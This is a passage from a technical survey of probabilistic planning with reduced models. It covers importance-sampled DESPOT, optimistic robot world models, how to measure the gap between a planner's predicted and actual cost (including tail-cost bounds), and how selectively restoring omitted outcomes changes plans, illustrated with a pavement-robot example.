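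$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(s_i)\,\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}, \qquad s_i \sim q.$$

The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ is above zero for every event that contributes to the cost. For a sequence of events, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step.

Suppose that an accident that destroys the pavement robot has a cost of 50,000 and a true probability of 0.001, but the planner samples it with probability 0.2. About 100 of 500 sampled futures then contain the accident, each with a weight of $0.001/0.2 = 0.005$. With these weights, the accident adds $100 \times 0.005 \times 50{,}000 / 500 = 50$ to the estimated cost, which equals its true expected cost of $0.001 \times 50{,}000$. Without the weights, it would add 10,000, and the planner might choose not to drive at all.

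Luo and colleagues added this method to DESPOT to make IS-DESPOT. They proved that, for estimating the value of a fixed policy, the best $q$ for a starting state is proportional to the state's probability times $\sqrt{m^2 + v}$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the total reward from that state. A state should therefore get extra samples if its total reward is far from zero on average or varies widely.

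The simplest test comparing IS-DESPOT with DESPOT has a tiger behind one of two doors. The tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01, but opening that door when the tiger is there brings a penalty of 10,000. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, with a penalty of 1, and hears the correct side 85% of the time. IS-DESPOT learned to sample the rare case with probability 0.60 and was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, a level DESPOT did not reach with 500.

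A sample of 500 scenarios misses an event of probability 0.01 less than 1% of the time. But once the agent has heard the tiger on the left, the probability that it is on the right falls to about 0.0018. A new sample of 500 then misses that case 41% of the time, even though opening the right-hand door would still lose about 8 points on average. These misses probably explain much of DESPOT's poor result.

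The table shows average total reward, with 95% confidence intervals, for four of Luo and colleagues' five simulated tasks. Higher is better. "Normalised" means the planner divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which introduces a small bias but often makes the estimate less variable.

| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tiger | −2.20 ± 1.78 | 3.70 ± 0.49 | 3.75 ± 0.47 |
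| Aircraft collision avoidance | −1.05 ± 0.27 | −0.87 ± 0.19 | −0.44 ± 0.12 |
| Finding landmines | −11.09 ± 2.45 | −3.45 ± 1.76 | −3.69 ± 1.80 |
| Collecting rock samples | 18.37 ± 0.28 | 18.30 ± 0.32 | 18.68 ± 0.28 |

In the aircraft task, only the normalised version is clearly better than DESPOT. The method makes little difference in rock sampling, which has no rare event with a large penalty.

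Luo and colleagues also tested IS-DESPOT on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. In a staged encounter, a man walked towards a shop and then suddenly turned towards a garage. DESPOT had sampled almost no scenarios in which he turned, so it accelerated and then had to make an emergency stop. IS-DESPOT held its speed, slowed down when he turned, and let him pass.

Each planner drove ten metres among six pedestrians in 15,000 simulated trials. The collision rate was nearly four times lower with IS-DESPOT, while travel time and smoothness were similar. Collisions occurred in fewer than one trial in a thousand with either planner, so the ratio depends on a small number of events. Raising the penalty for a collision did little to reduce the rate. This makes sense if the samples are the problem, since a penalty has no effect on a plan when none of the sampled futures contains a collision.

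The main difficulty is knowing which events matter. For the vehicle, Luo and colleagues studied earlier near-collisions and found three causes: pedestrians who suddenly changed direction, brakes that failed several steps in a row, and people who walked straight into the vehicle. They then raised the sampling probability of these events by hand. This method would not have identified a danger that had not yet caused a near-collision.

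Sampling probabilities chosen by intuition can also work poorly. In a version of the game Pac-Man, Luo and colleagues increased the probability of sampling ghosts that chase the player by the same amount at every distance. The average score was 317.0, compared with 317.9 without importance sampling. It rose to 326.9 when they used probabilities that were learned from simulations and varied with distance.

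Learning them requires a realistic simulator and a person to choose the features that describe a state. Luo and colleagues used 50,000 simulations for each task, without importance sampling. An event that occurs once in 100,000 simulations has a 61% chance of never appearing in those 50,000, so the method can still miss rare events, as the planner it is meant to improve does, but the events it misses are much rarer.

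### Outcomes that a model never learned

Importance sampling needs the true probability $p$, or at least a simulator that can produce the event. A planner that uses a learned world model may have neither. A world model is usually a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action, for instance by generating a video of a robot's next few seconds. If the network assigns zero probability to a failure, the weight $p/q$ is also zero, no matter how often the planner samples that failure.

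A designer who deleted the slide from the model to save computation can put it back, and a planner that missed it in one sample can draw another. But if the network never learned that the robot can slide, someone has to collect evidence of slides before it can learn this. Even a network that has learned the right frequencies may output only the most likely next state, which makes it behave like a most-likely-outcome determinization. The 2026 studies of robot world models compare predictions with what happened, but do not establish which of these causes is responsible for the errors.

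Training data is one plausible cause. *MiraBench* (2026) attributes some of the errors to a "learned success prior", which networks acquire by training mostly on recordings of robots that succeed. In one of its cases, the instruction states that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean lift. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot fails to grasp a piece of fruit but the model predicts a successful grasp. These cases do not show how common the error is.

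*DreamTrue* (2026) gives a direct comparison of predicted and actual success. It covers three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting, with four robot policies, which makes 24 combinations. The world models generated videos from 240 recorded action sequences, people judged whether each video showed success, and a conventional simulator supplied the true results. For the baseline model, the fitted line is

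$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{actual success} + 0.087.$$

The model therefore overestimates the worst policies most. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 91% of the time. DreamTrue's training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost eliminated the upward bias. These results come from its developers, who tested only about ten action sequences per combination.

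Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether world models predict when a small change in a scene will make a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's simulated success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the rates again with new random seeds. They also ran the same policy ten times per scene in each of seven world models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, or 95%, the model predicted too small a change. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the actual success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one no change, and two a drop of only 20 points.

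The 95% does not measure how often the models are optimistic, because a model can also predict too small a change by being too pessimistic about the easier scene. Zhang and colleagues also chose the pairs for their large differences, and any model whose predictions depend little on the scene will do badly on those. The result shows that the models are insensitive to conditions that matter, which is enough to make a fragile policy look robust.

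Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that models were similarly insensitive to the robot's actions. They altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. A model with further training on its standard data scored 80% of 484 such failures in simulation above 0.5, where a higher score means success is more likely. Its scores averaged 0.602 for the failures and 0.605 for matching successes, so they barely distinguished the two.

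Xu and colleagues explain that this can happen when the training data contain only one action for each situation, because a model that ignores the action can then fit the data as well as one that takes it into account. On the pavement, recordings of a robot that always drove slowly would contain some slides but no information about how much more often it slides at high speed. A model trained on them could predict the recorded runs correctly and still rank the two speeds wrongly.

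Their remedy is to train the model on the altered runs, both failures and successes, with their actual results. In four separately trained models, the share of failures with a score above 0.5 fell to between 30% and 43%. On a physical robot arm, an automatic measure classed 27 of 30 predictions for failed actions as closer to success before this training and 10 of 30 after it. The measure probably exaggerates the problem. Three people judged the predicted videos for 15 of the failed actions and saw success in 8 from a model without the new training and in none from the retrained model. The measure had classed 13 and 6 of these videos, respectively, as closer to success.

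Lower scores can make a model less optimistic without making its predictions better. On one set of longer tasks, Xu and colleagues' models scored only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but they also scored about 99% of successes at 0.5 or below. A model that predicts failure for every action is no use for choosing between them.

Better predictions did not improve control either. Average task success in the main simulations was 96.8% with standard training and 96.6% with the altered training. In another simulated environment, one version of the altered training reduced the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Using the model to pick the best of several candidate actions brought no statistically significant benefit.

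There is still little evidence on how learned models affect planning. These studies mostly judge predictions for given policies or action sequences, and they do not measure the optimism gap of a plan found by searching the learned model for the lowest cost. That gap could be larger, because the search tends to select plans whose failures the model does not predict. The studies also do not test language models that predict the next state in words, so the error rates they report should not be applied to planners that use such models.

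## Measuring the optimism

The planner has already calculated the predicted cost, so a designer needs the actual cost to find the optimism gap. The designer can calculate the actual cost exactly, estimate it by simulation, or find only upper and lower limits for it.

### Following the agent from plan to plan

For the exact calculation, Pineda and Zilberstein use a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain moves over the pairs $(s,j)$ from their reduced models, where $j$ counts the exceptions that the current plan still allows for. Let $\pi_k$ be the best policy in the reduced model with $k$ exceptions, $T'$ that model's transition function on the pairs, and $T$ the true probabilities. The chain starts at $(s_0,k)$ and moves from $(s,j)$ to $(s',j')$ with probability

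$$\begin{cases}T'\big((s,j),\,\pi_k(s,j),\,(s',j')\big) & \text{if } j>0\\[3pt] T\big(s,\,\pi_k(s,0),\,s'\big) & \text{if } j=0 \text{ and } j'=k\\[3pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

While $j$ is above zero, $T'$ uses the true probabilities, so the first line describes an agent following its plan in the full model. The second line describes replanning, when any outcome of the old plan's last action can occur with its true probability and the counter returns to $k$. The actual cost is the chain's expected total cost from $(s_0,k)$.

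On the pavement with $k=1$, the chain needs two equations per segment. The pair $(i,1)$ costs 3 and leads to $(i+1,1)$ with probability 0.98 and to $(\text{street}_i,0)$ with probability 0.02. The pair $(\text{street}_i,0)$ costs 100 and leads to $(i+1,1)$. The expected total cost is again 50.

Replanning lowers the actual cost in this example. The first plan is to drive slowly until the first slide and fast afterwards. If the robot followed it to the end, the expected cost in the full model would be about 55.1. A designer who evaluated only the first plan would therefore overestimate the actual cost.

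The method requires a plan for every state of the reduced model, since the agent might have to replan in any of them. Pineda and Zilberstein acknowledge that such universal plans are considered impractical in large problems. When $k$ is above zero, computing one takes longer than solving the original problem by value iteration, so anyone with enough time for the evaluation could have computed the optimal policy instead. The method is useful mainly for comparing reduced models on small problems before using them on larger ones. A small problem can still have tens of thousands of states, though. Pineda and Zilberstein chose their reductions on a racetrack with 1,367 states and then calculated exact costs on one with 34,897.

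The chain also assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same pair. This assumption fails for a planner that runs out of time and acts on its best estimates so far, so they used 10,000 simulated runs for that variant instead. The chain adds up only the costs of actions, so computing a new plan does not increase the total unless the designer gives it a cost.

### How many simulated runs are enough

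Simulation doesn't require a universal plan. The designer runs the agent many times in the full model, letting it plan, act and replan, and averages the total cost of the runs. On the original pavement, the cost of a run at high speed has a standard deviation of about 95, so the average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 9.5. That is precise enough to show that a prediction of 10 is far below the true average of 110.

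Estimating the probability of a rare event takes many more runs. An event that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of never occurring in 100 runs. If an event has not occurred in $n$ runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$, this bound is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

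| Runs | Chance of missing an event that occurs in 1% of runs | Upper limit on the probability of an event that never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 6% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein averaged their results over 100 trials, so if they counted zero negative side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. In triangle tireworld, 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, although the structure of that problem, unlike that of most problems, guarantees that the chosen route is safe.

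Suppose again that a car destroys the pavement robot in one slide out of a hundred, with a loss of 50,000. At high speed this happens in about 1% of crossings and raises the true average to about 600. An evaluation of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such accident, which gives an average of around 110. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives around 610, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives at least 1,100. Reducing the standard error to 50 would take about 10,000 runs.

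The usual confidence interval does not protect the designer in the first of these cases. Its width depends on the spread of the observed costs, which is small without an accident, so the designer would report roughly $110 \pm 19$. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed tools that check probabilistic models by random simulation and found that many use statistical methods that give wrong results more often than their stated error rates allow. For expected rewards, which correspond to expected costs here, Budde and colleagues look for a limit on how large a run's total can be and recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality.

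In its one-sided form, this inequality guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the sample overstates the share of runs below any given cost by at most

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 runs and $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon$ is 0.122. The designer has to allow for 12.2% of runs having the maximum possible cost, about 50,900 here, so the upper limit on the average cost is above 6,000. This limit is ten times too high, but it does not rule out the true average, as the interval $110\pm19$ does.

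The optimizer's curse applies to simulation too. If a designer uses LEARNING-DET to pick the determinization that did best in one set of runs, the designer needs new runs to estimate its actual cost.

A simulation also contains only what the full model contains. Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*, therefore test plans for an underwater robot in a physics simulator that is separate from the planner's own model and varies the currents and visibility. Their planner considers only a few waypoints and produces several plans, each for a different attitude to risk. The shortest plan took 293 seconds on average with a variance of 1.92, and another took 294 seconds with a variance of 0.02. They regard the second as arguably the safest. If the variances are in seconds squared, the standard deviations are only 1.4 and 0.14 seconds,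 so a mission planner would hardly notice the difference in timing.

### Limits from the probability dropped

A designer can sometimes bound the actual cost without evaluating the dropped outcomes. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) does this for POMDPs, using a simplified model that leaves out some states and observations but does not rescale the remaining probabilities. Those probabilities sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the total probability of what was left out. The reduced models described so far lose this information because they rescale.

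Their result, restated for costs, compares a policy's actual cost with its cost on the runs that the simplified model keeps. Let $m_t$ be the probability that a run has stayed within the kept outcomes for its first $t$ actions, so $m_0=1$ if the start is known. Let $\bar C$ be the expected cost counted only while a run stays within them. Let $h_t$ and $H_t$ be the smallest and largest costs that could still follow if the run leaves them at action $t$. For a run of at most $n$ actions,

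$$\bar C+\sum_{t=1}^{n}(m_{t-1}-m_t)\,h_t\;\le\;\text{actual cost}\;\le\;\bar C+\sum_{t=1}^{n}(m_{t-1}-m_t)\,H_t.$$

The difference $m_{t-1}-m_t$ is the probability of leaving at action $t$. The calculation treats everything after that point as unknown, using the best case for the lower limit and the worst case for the upper limit.

If the model keeps no slides, a robot at high speed has a 0.1 probability of sliding on the first segment, which takes it outside the model. It could then incur anything from 109 (one recovery and nine clean segments) to 1,009 (a slide on every segment). Adding up all ten segments gives the first row of the table. In the second row, the model also keeps runs with exactly one slide.

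| Runs kept | Limits for "always fast" | Limits for "always slow" |
|---|---|---|
| No slides | 75.1 to 423.8 | 48.3 to 133.7 |
| At most one slide | 101.5 to 186.3 | 49.9 to 54.4 |
| All | 110 | 50 |

The first row already shows that the prediction of 10 is too low, because the actual cost of driving fast is at least 75.1. It does not show which speed is better, because the two ranges overlap. In the second row the ranges no longer overlap, so the designer can reject "always fast" in favour of "always slow" without working out any run with two or more slides. Barenboim and Indelman use the same test to discard actions during planning, and can stop the search once only one action is left. Their limits hold with certainty, whereas the guarantees of sampling planners such as DESPOT hold with high probability. However, Barenboim and Indelman's planner needs the actual probabilities, not just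 a simulator.

In *Simplified POMDP Planning with an Alternative Observation Space and Formal Performance Guarantees*, Kong and Indelman (2024) apply a similar idea to a planner that replaces the observations with a more compact set. They bound how far the planner's values can be from the original problem's best values, and use the bounds to switch between simpler and fuller versions until they can identify the best action.

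If every policy's predicted cost is within $B$ of its actual cost, the regret is at most $2B$ by Lobel and Parr's argument, because the model can underestimate the chosen policy's cost by up to $B$ and overestimate the best policy's cost by up to $B$. On the pavement, $B$ is 100, so the limit is 200, but the actual regret is 60. The limit is loose because part of the error is the same for both speeds.

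These bounds become useless when the largest possible loss is very large. With a loss of 50,000 for a destroyed robot and no slides in the model, the upper limit for driving fast is above 32,000, because any dropped slide might be fatal, while the true average is about 600. To get a tighter limit, the designer would have to include the fact that only one slide in a hundred is fatal, which puts part of the dropped outcome back into the calculation.

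### Tail cost and the chance of reaching the goal

All the figures so far concern the average, which can look acceptable even when a sizeable share of runs goes badly. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012) object to limits on expected costs for this reason in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*. A rule keeping the pavement robot's average cost below 120 would permit high speed, although 26% of high-speed crossings cost 210 or more.

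Tail cost, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost over the worst given share of runs. For a share $\alpha$ and a total cost $X$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_w\Big\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-w,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $w$ is the cost at which the worst share of runs begins, and the second term adds the average excess over that cost. For the worst 5% of runs at high speed, $w$ is 310, the cost of a crossing with three slides. Four or more slides occur in 1.3% of runs and add 29, so the tail cost is about 339. At low speed, $w$ is 130 and the excess adds 34, so the tail cost is about 164.

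The threshold $w$, called value at risk, is itself a common measure, but it would remain 310 even if every crossing with four or more slides cost a million. Ermon and colleagues mention a related criterion from earlier work that excludes outcomes with a probability below a chosen level. A designer who evaluated a reduced model this way could leave the same rare outcomes out of both the plan and the test.

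When there are dead ends, a study also needs to measure the probability of reaching the goal, because the average cost of successful runs can fall when the risk rises. For example, if a car destroys the robot in one slide out of a hundred, successful high-speed crossings cost about 109 on average. This is slightly less than when no car can hit the robot, because the average excludes the fatal slides.

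The next table compares the two speeds on several measures. The predictions come from the model without slides, and only the last row includes the cars.

| Measure | High speed, predicted | High speed, actual | Low speed, predicted | Low speed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 110 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 10 | 339 | 30 | 164 |
| Largest possible cost | 10 | 1,010 | 30 | 1,030 |
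| Share of runs that cost at most 20 | 100% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of runs that reach the goal | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.8% |

Low speed has a lower average cost, a lower cost in the worst 5% of runs and a higher chance of reaching the goal. But if the robot's battery allowed a total cost of only 20, only high speed would have any chance of success. High speed also has the lower worst-case cost, because a crossing with ten slides costs slightly less when the robot drives fast between them. Such a crossing has a probability of one in ten billion, which is a good reason not to judge this robot by its worst case. The size of the optimism also depends on the measure. At high speed, the average cost is 100 above the prediction and the tail cost is 329 above it.

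Leaving a rare outcome out of a model can barely change the predicted average cost while greatly understating the cost of the worst runs. Suppose a route costs 600, except that one run in a thousand costs an extra 10,000. A model without this outcome predicts 600 for every run. The true average is 610, so the model underestimates it by less than 2%, but the worst 5% of runs average 800 and the worst 0.1% average 10,600. In general, if an outcome with probability $p$ adds $L$ to an otherwise constant cost, omitting it lowers the predicted average by $pL$ and the predicted average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs by $pL/\alpha$, as long as $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$. For the worst 5% of runs, the error is therefore twenty times the error in the overall average.

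Guarantees about the tail are harder to get for the same reason. Pariente and Indelman (2024), in *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees*, bounded the tail cost of a policy by using a simplified model, and Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, give the bound in a form that is easy to interpret. Let $X$ be the actual total cost, $Y$ the total cost in the simplified model, and $b$ the largest possible cost. Suppose that for every cost level, the simplified model overstates the share of runs at or below that level by at most $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\alpha$,

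$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\,b+\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha-\epsilon}(Y).$$

The simplified model might miss some of the runs in the worst share altogether, so the bound assigns those runs the largest possible cost, $b$. If $\epsilon$ reaches $\alpha$, the model might miss every run in the worst share, and the bound equals $b$.

A pavement model without slides misses 65% of the runs at high speed, so it can only bound the tail cost for the worst 5% at 1,010. A model that allows three slides misses 1.3% of the runs. It predicts a tail cost of 310, compared with a true value of 339 and a bound of 489. Its average, about 108.5, is almost exactly right.

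The condition is harder to meet on longer runs because Pariente and Indelman obtain $\epsilon$ by summing the expected differences between the two models at each step. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, from September 2026, applies CVaR to immediate costs instead of the total cost, and the two results can differ greatly.

At high speed, adding up the worst 5% of outcomes on each pavement segment gives 1,010, compared with 339 for the crossing as a whole, because the sum assumes a bad outcome on every segment.

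Estimating tail cost from simulation also takes more runs. Pariente and Indelman show that the same bound applies when a sample of runs replaces the simplified model and $\epsilon$ comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ falls below 0.05 only after about 600 runs, so with a smaller sample the upper limit on the cost of the worst 5% is just the largest possible cost. Even 10,000 runs of the fast robot would typically guarantee only that its tail cost is below about 510.

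### What published tables leave out

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein evaluated their planners by the number of negative side effects, the cost of reaching the goal and the planning time. Their 2019 tables for the racetrack, sailing and vehicle-charging problems report regret, the cost above the optimum. Pineda and Zilberstein's 2019 racetrack results also compare each planner's cost with the optimal cost. Neither comparison shows how far a planner's actual cost was from the cost it predicted.

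Regret is the right measure for choosing between planners, but it does not measure optimism. When recovery from a slide costs 20, the fast plan has zero regret but costs three times as much as predicted. An operator who budgeted the predicted amount would run out of money, even though a table of regret would list the plan as perfect.

The gap is also easier to measure than regret on large problems. Calculating regret requires the optimal cost, which often takes too much computation to find, which is why reduced models exist. A study can calculate the gap from just simulated runs and a prediction the planner has already made. An agent that replans makes a new prediction each time, so a study could also compare each prediction with the cost the agent went on to incur.

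A study of planning with reduced models should therefore report:

- the predicted cost at the start and the actual cost, with the optimal cost where it is available;
- which outcomes the model left out, and how likely a run is to include at least one of them;
- the share of runs that reached the goal, and how the average treats the runs that did not;
- the tail cost for a share chosen in advance, and whether it refers to the total or, as in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), to immediate costs;
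- the number of runs, whether they are separate from those used to choose the model, and an upper limit on the probability of any serious accident that never occurred in them.

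## Putting outcomes back where they matter

A designer who measures a large optimism gap can close it by returning to the full model, but then loses the computing time that the reduced model saved. Restoring only some of the dropped outcomes is a compromise. How well it works depends on which outcomes the designer restores, in which states, and how many occurrences of them the model allows.

### Allowing a few exceptions

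On the ten-segment pavement, the planner chooses low speed once its model allows one slide per run. The predicted cost is about 46.6, and the actual cost is 50.

On a much longer pavement, one exception is too few. After the first slide the counter is at zero, and the model treats all the remaining segments as free of slides. In the model, then, a slide costs 100 but also makes the rest of the journey cheaper. Let $E_m$ be that saving when $m$ segments remain, which is the predicted cost with one slide still allowed minus the predicted cost with none. For a robot that drives slowly until its first slide, $E_m = 200\,(1-0.98^m)$. A segment costs 6 more at high speed than at low speed (11 instead of 5), but high speed also makes a slide more likely by 0.08. In the model, the predicted cost of choosing high speed now, minus that of choosing low speed, is therefore

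$$6 - 0.08\,E_m.$$

This is negative once $E_m$ exceeds 75, which happens when at least 24 segments follow the current one. On a pavement of 100 segments, the robot would drive fast over the first 76 and slowly over the last 24, even though it replans after every slide. Its expected cost would be $76\times 11+24\times 5=956$, compared with 500 for driving slowly throughout. A limit that works on a short problem may therefore fail on a longer one of the same kind.

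Pineda and Zilberstein tested several limits on a simulated racetrack. The car's state is its position on a grid and its velocity in two directions. On each move the driver can change each component of the velocity by at most one unit, which gives nine actions. The driver tries to reach the finish in as few moves as possible. The car slips and keeps the same velocity with probability 0.1, and the acceleration is off in one direction with probability 0.05.

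The track had 34,897 states and three alternative finishes. In the table's reduced models, each action has one primary outcome, the most likely one. Pineda and Zilberstein used their Markov chain to calculate the costs exactly. They averaged the planning times, which include replanning, over 500 simulated runs. The times are apparently in milliseconds.

| Exceptions allowed | Cost above optimal (finishes 1, 2, 3) | Planning time (finishes 1, 2, 3) |
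|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5%, 34.6%, 19.2% | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2.4%, 3.7%, 3.5% | 26, 136, 126 |
| 2 | 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.5% | 495, 1,309, 1,723 |
| 3 | 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.8% | 3,640, 4,871, 8,093 |
| Full model | 0% | 7,610, 8,244, 6,813 |

The first exception removes more than four fifths of the regret and takes less than 2% of the full model's planning time. The third is not worth the extra planning time, since it lowers the cost by less than one percentage point and, for the third finish, makes planning slower than with the full model. The counter can split each state into as many as four copies, and a planner that allows three exceptions can reach many of them and may also have to plan more than once.

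These planners had as much time as they needed. In another experiment, Pineda and Zilberstein gave each planner between 0.05 and 6.4 seconds per action. When the limit was 0.2 seconds or less, the model with one primary outcome and one exception clearly did best. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds to reach a comparable cost. Models with no exceptions did not improve with more time because the planner had already solved them. *POrTAL* lists the same weakness among the limitations of FF-Replan.

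Pineda and Zilberstein also tried a planner that starts with a limit of zero exceptions and raises it each time it solves its current model. It did no better than a planner with a well-chosen fixed limit, but the designer doesn't have to choose the limit.

An earlier experiment by Pineda and Zilberstein (2014) added planning time to the cost of the run. Each move took one second, and each second of planning that delayed the car cost as much as a move. This put the models without exceptions at a disadvantage, because their plans include no action for when the car slips. A moving car can't wait for a new plan, so the simulation made it brake to a halt first and counted the cost of stopping. The table gives the total costs on a track with 34,991 states.

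| Model | Finish 1 | Finish 2 | Finish 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 19.28 | 17.85 | 21.93 |
| One primary outcome, no exceptions | 18.82 | 18.76 | 26.12 |
| Two primary outcomes, no exceptions | 17.62 | 15.97 | 23.53 |
| One primary outcome, one exception | 14.58 | 13.78 | 18.91 |
| Two primary outcomes, one exception | 14.88 | 13.82 | 19.16 |

The determinization needed at most 5 milliseconds of planning and the full model needed 3.5 to 4.9 seconds, yet the determinization had a higher total cost for two of the three finishes. The model with one primary outcome and one exception had the lowest total cost for all three. That ranking depends on how long a move takes relative to planning. If each move took a minute instead of a second and nothing else changed, planning would add less than a tenth of a move to the full model's cost. The full model would then have the lowest total cost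 for the second and third finishes, and the model with two primary outcomes and one exception would have the lowest for the first, by a very small margin.

The evidence from larger problems is less direct. FF-LAO\*, the planner that combines a limited number of exceptions with FF, solved 1,078 of 1,200 rounds in the four domains from the 2008 competition. FF-H+, an improved hindsight planner, solved at most 1,084 with a longer time limit. Pineda and Zilberstein could not obtain the code for FF-H+, so they took its figure from the paper that introduced it. In three of the four domains, FF-LAO\* did best without any exceptions, so its result there comes from having the right primary outcomes. Only the exploding blocks domain needed exceptions.

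### Keeping a second outcome

Exceptions restore every outcome, but only for a limited number of occurrences. A designer can instead make a second outcome primary, so the model includes it however often it occurs. On three other racetracks, Pineda and Zilberstein compared the best determinization with the best model that keeps up to two outcomes per action, with no exceptions allowed in either.

| Track | States | Best determinization, cost above optimal | Best two-outcome model, cost above optimal |
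|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9% | 5% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28% | 7% |
| Large | 24,587 | 49% | 12% |

To limit the number of candidates, they divided the nine actions into three groups, according to whether the car accelerates in two directions, one or none, and kept the same outcomes for every action in a group. The best two-outcome model can't be worse than the best determinization, because a model that keeps up to two outcomes may also keep just one. The table shows how much a well-chosen second outcome can help.

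Adding a particular second outcome can still make the plan worse. On the track with 34,897 states, Pineda and Zilberstein added one outcome to the most-likely-outcome model, a slip when the car accelerates in one direction. With no exceptions allowed, this lowered the average number of moves from 19.16 to 18.35 for the first finish and from 20.14 to 19.28 for the second, but raised it from 23.83 to 24.09 for the third. The added outcome also raised the average slightly for all three finishes when the model allowed two exceptions, and for the third finish when it allowed three. In total, the model with more outcomes produced the worse plan in five of the twelve comparisons. Raising the limit on exceptions lowered the average number of moves every time.

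Restoring one omitted outcome can make a plan worse because the errors from two omissions may cancel each other out. Suppose the pavement robot can take a covered walkway at a cost of 8 or a shortcut over wet grass at a cost of 1. On the grass, it crosses cleanly with probability 0.4. It gets stuck with probability 0.5, which adds a cost of 10, and slides into the street with probability 0.1, which adds a cost of 100.

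| Outcomes kept for the grass | Predicted cost of the grass | Choice | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| stuck | 11 | walkway | 8 |
| stuck, clean crossing | 6.6 | grass | 16 |
| all three | 16 | walkway | 8 |

The model with one outcome leaves out both the best result, a clean crossing, and the worst, and its prediction is high enough to keep the robot off the grass. Adding the clean crossing back corrects the first omission, but then nothing offsets the missing worst result, and the grass looks better than it is. Something similar may have happened on the racetrack. After the addition, the car could slip in the model when it accelerated in one direction but not in two, so accelerating in two directions may have looked more reliable than it was.

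The value of restoring an outcome also depends on what else is in the model. Suppose a planner is choosing between actions A and B, and the model includes only the outcome of A that costs 100. Restoring A's common, low-cost outcome saves 31 if the model includes both outcomes of B, because the planner then chooses A. It saves nothing if the model includes only B's low-cost outcome, because B still appears to cost less than A.

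This complicates the search for a good model. In many selection problems, an item adds less to a large collection than to a small one. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that adding the most useful item at each step gives a result not too far from the best. Outcomes do not have this property. In the example, A's cheap outcome adds more to the larger collection.

### Learning which outcomes to keep

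Pineda and Zilberstein's GREEDY-LEARN works in the opposite direction. It starts with all the outcomes of a small problem and removes them one at a time:

1. Make every outcome primary.
2. For each outcome in turn, calculate what the actual cost would be without it. Rule out any removal that creates a dead end.
3. Remove the outcome whose loss leaves the lowest actual cost.
4. Repeat until no action has more than $l$ outcomes, then continue for as long as the increase in cost stays within a set tolerance.

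They explain in their 2014 paper that starting from an empty model and adding outcomes would not work, because the first models would contain dead ends and have no finite cost to compare. Removing outcomes also partly avoids the problem with A and B, since the algorithm judges each outcome while the others are still in the model.

On a single pavement segment, the algorithm begins with two outcomes for each speed, a clean crossing and a slide. It can remove the slide at low speed or the clean crossing at high speed without any loss, because the planner still chooses low speed, at an actual cost of 5. Removing either of the other two outcomes would make the planner choose high speed, at a cost of 11. After the algorithm removes the first two, the robot in the reduced model always slides at high speed and never at low speed. LEARNING-DET would choose the same determinization after trying all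 four possible ones.

GREEDY-LEARN evaluates far fewer models than an exhaustive search when there are many actions. Ten actions with three outcomes each have 59,049 determinizations, but GREEDY-LEARN reaches one after twenty removals, evaluating at most 410 models. However, the exact evaluations are practical only on small problems, so the result is useful only if it carries over to large ones.

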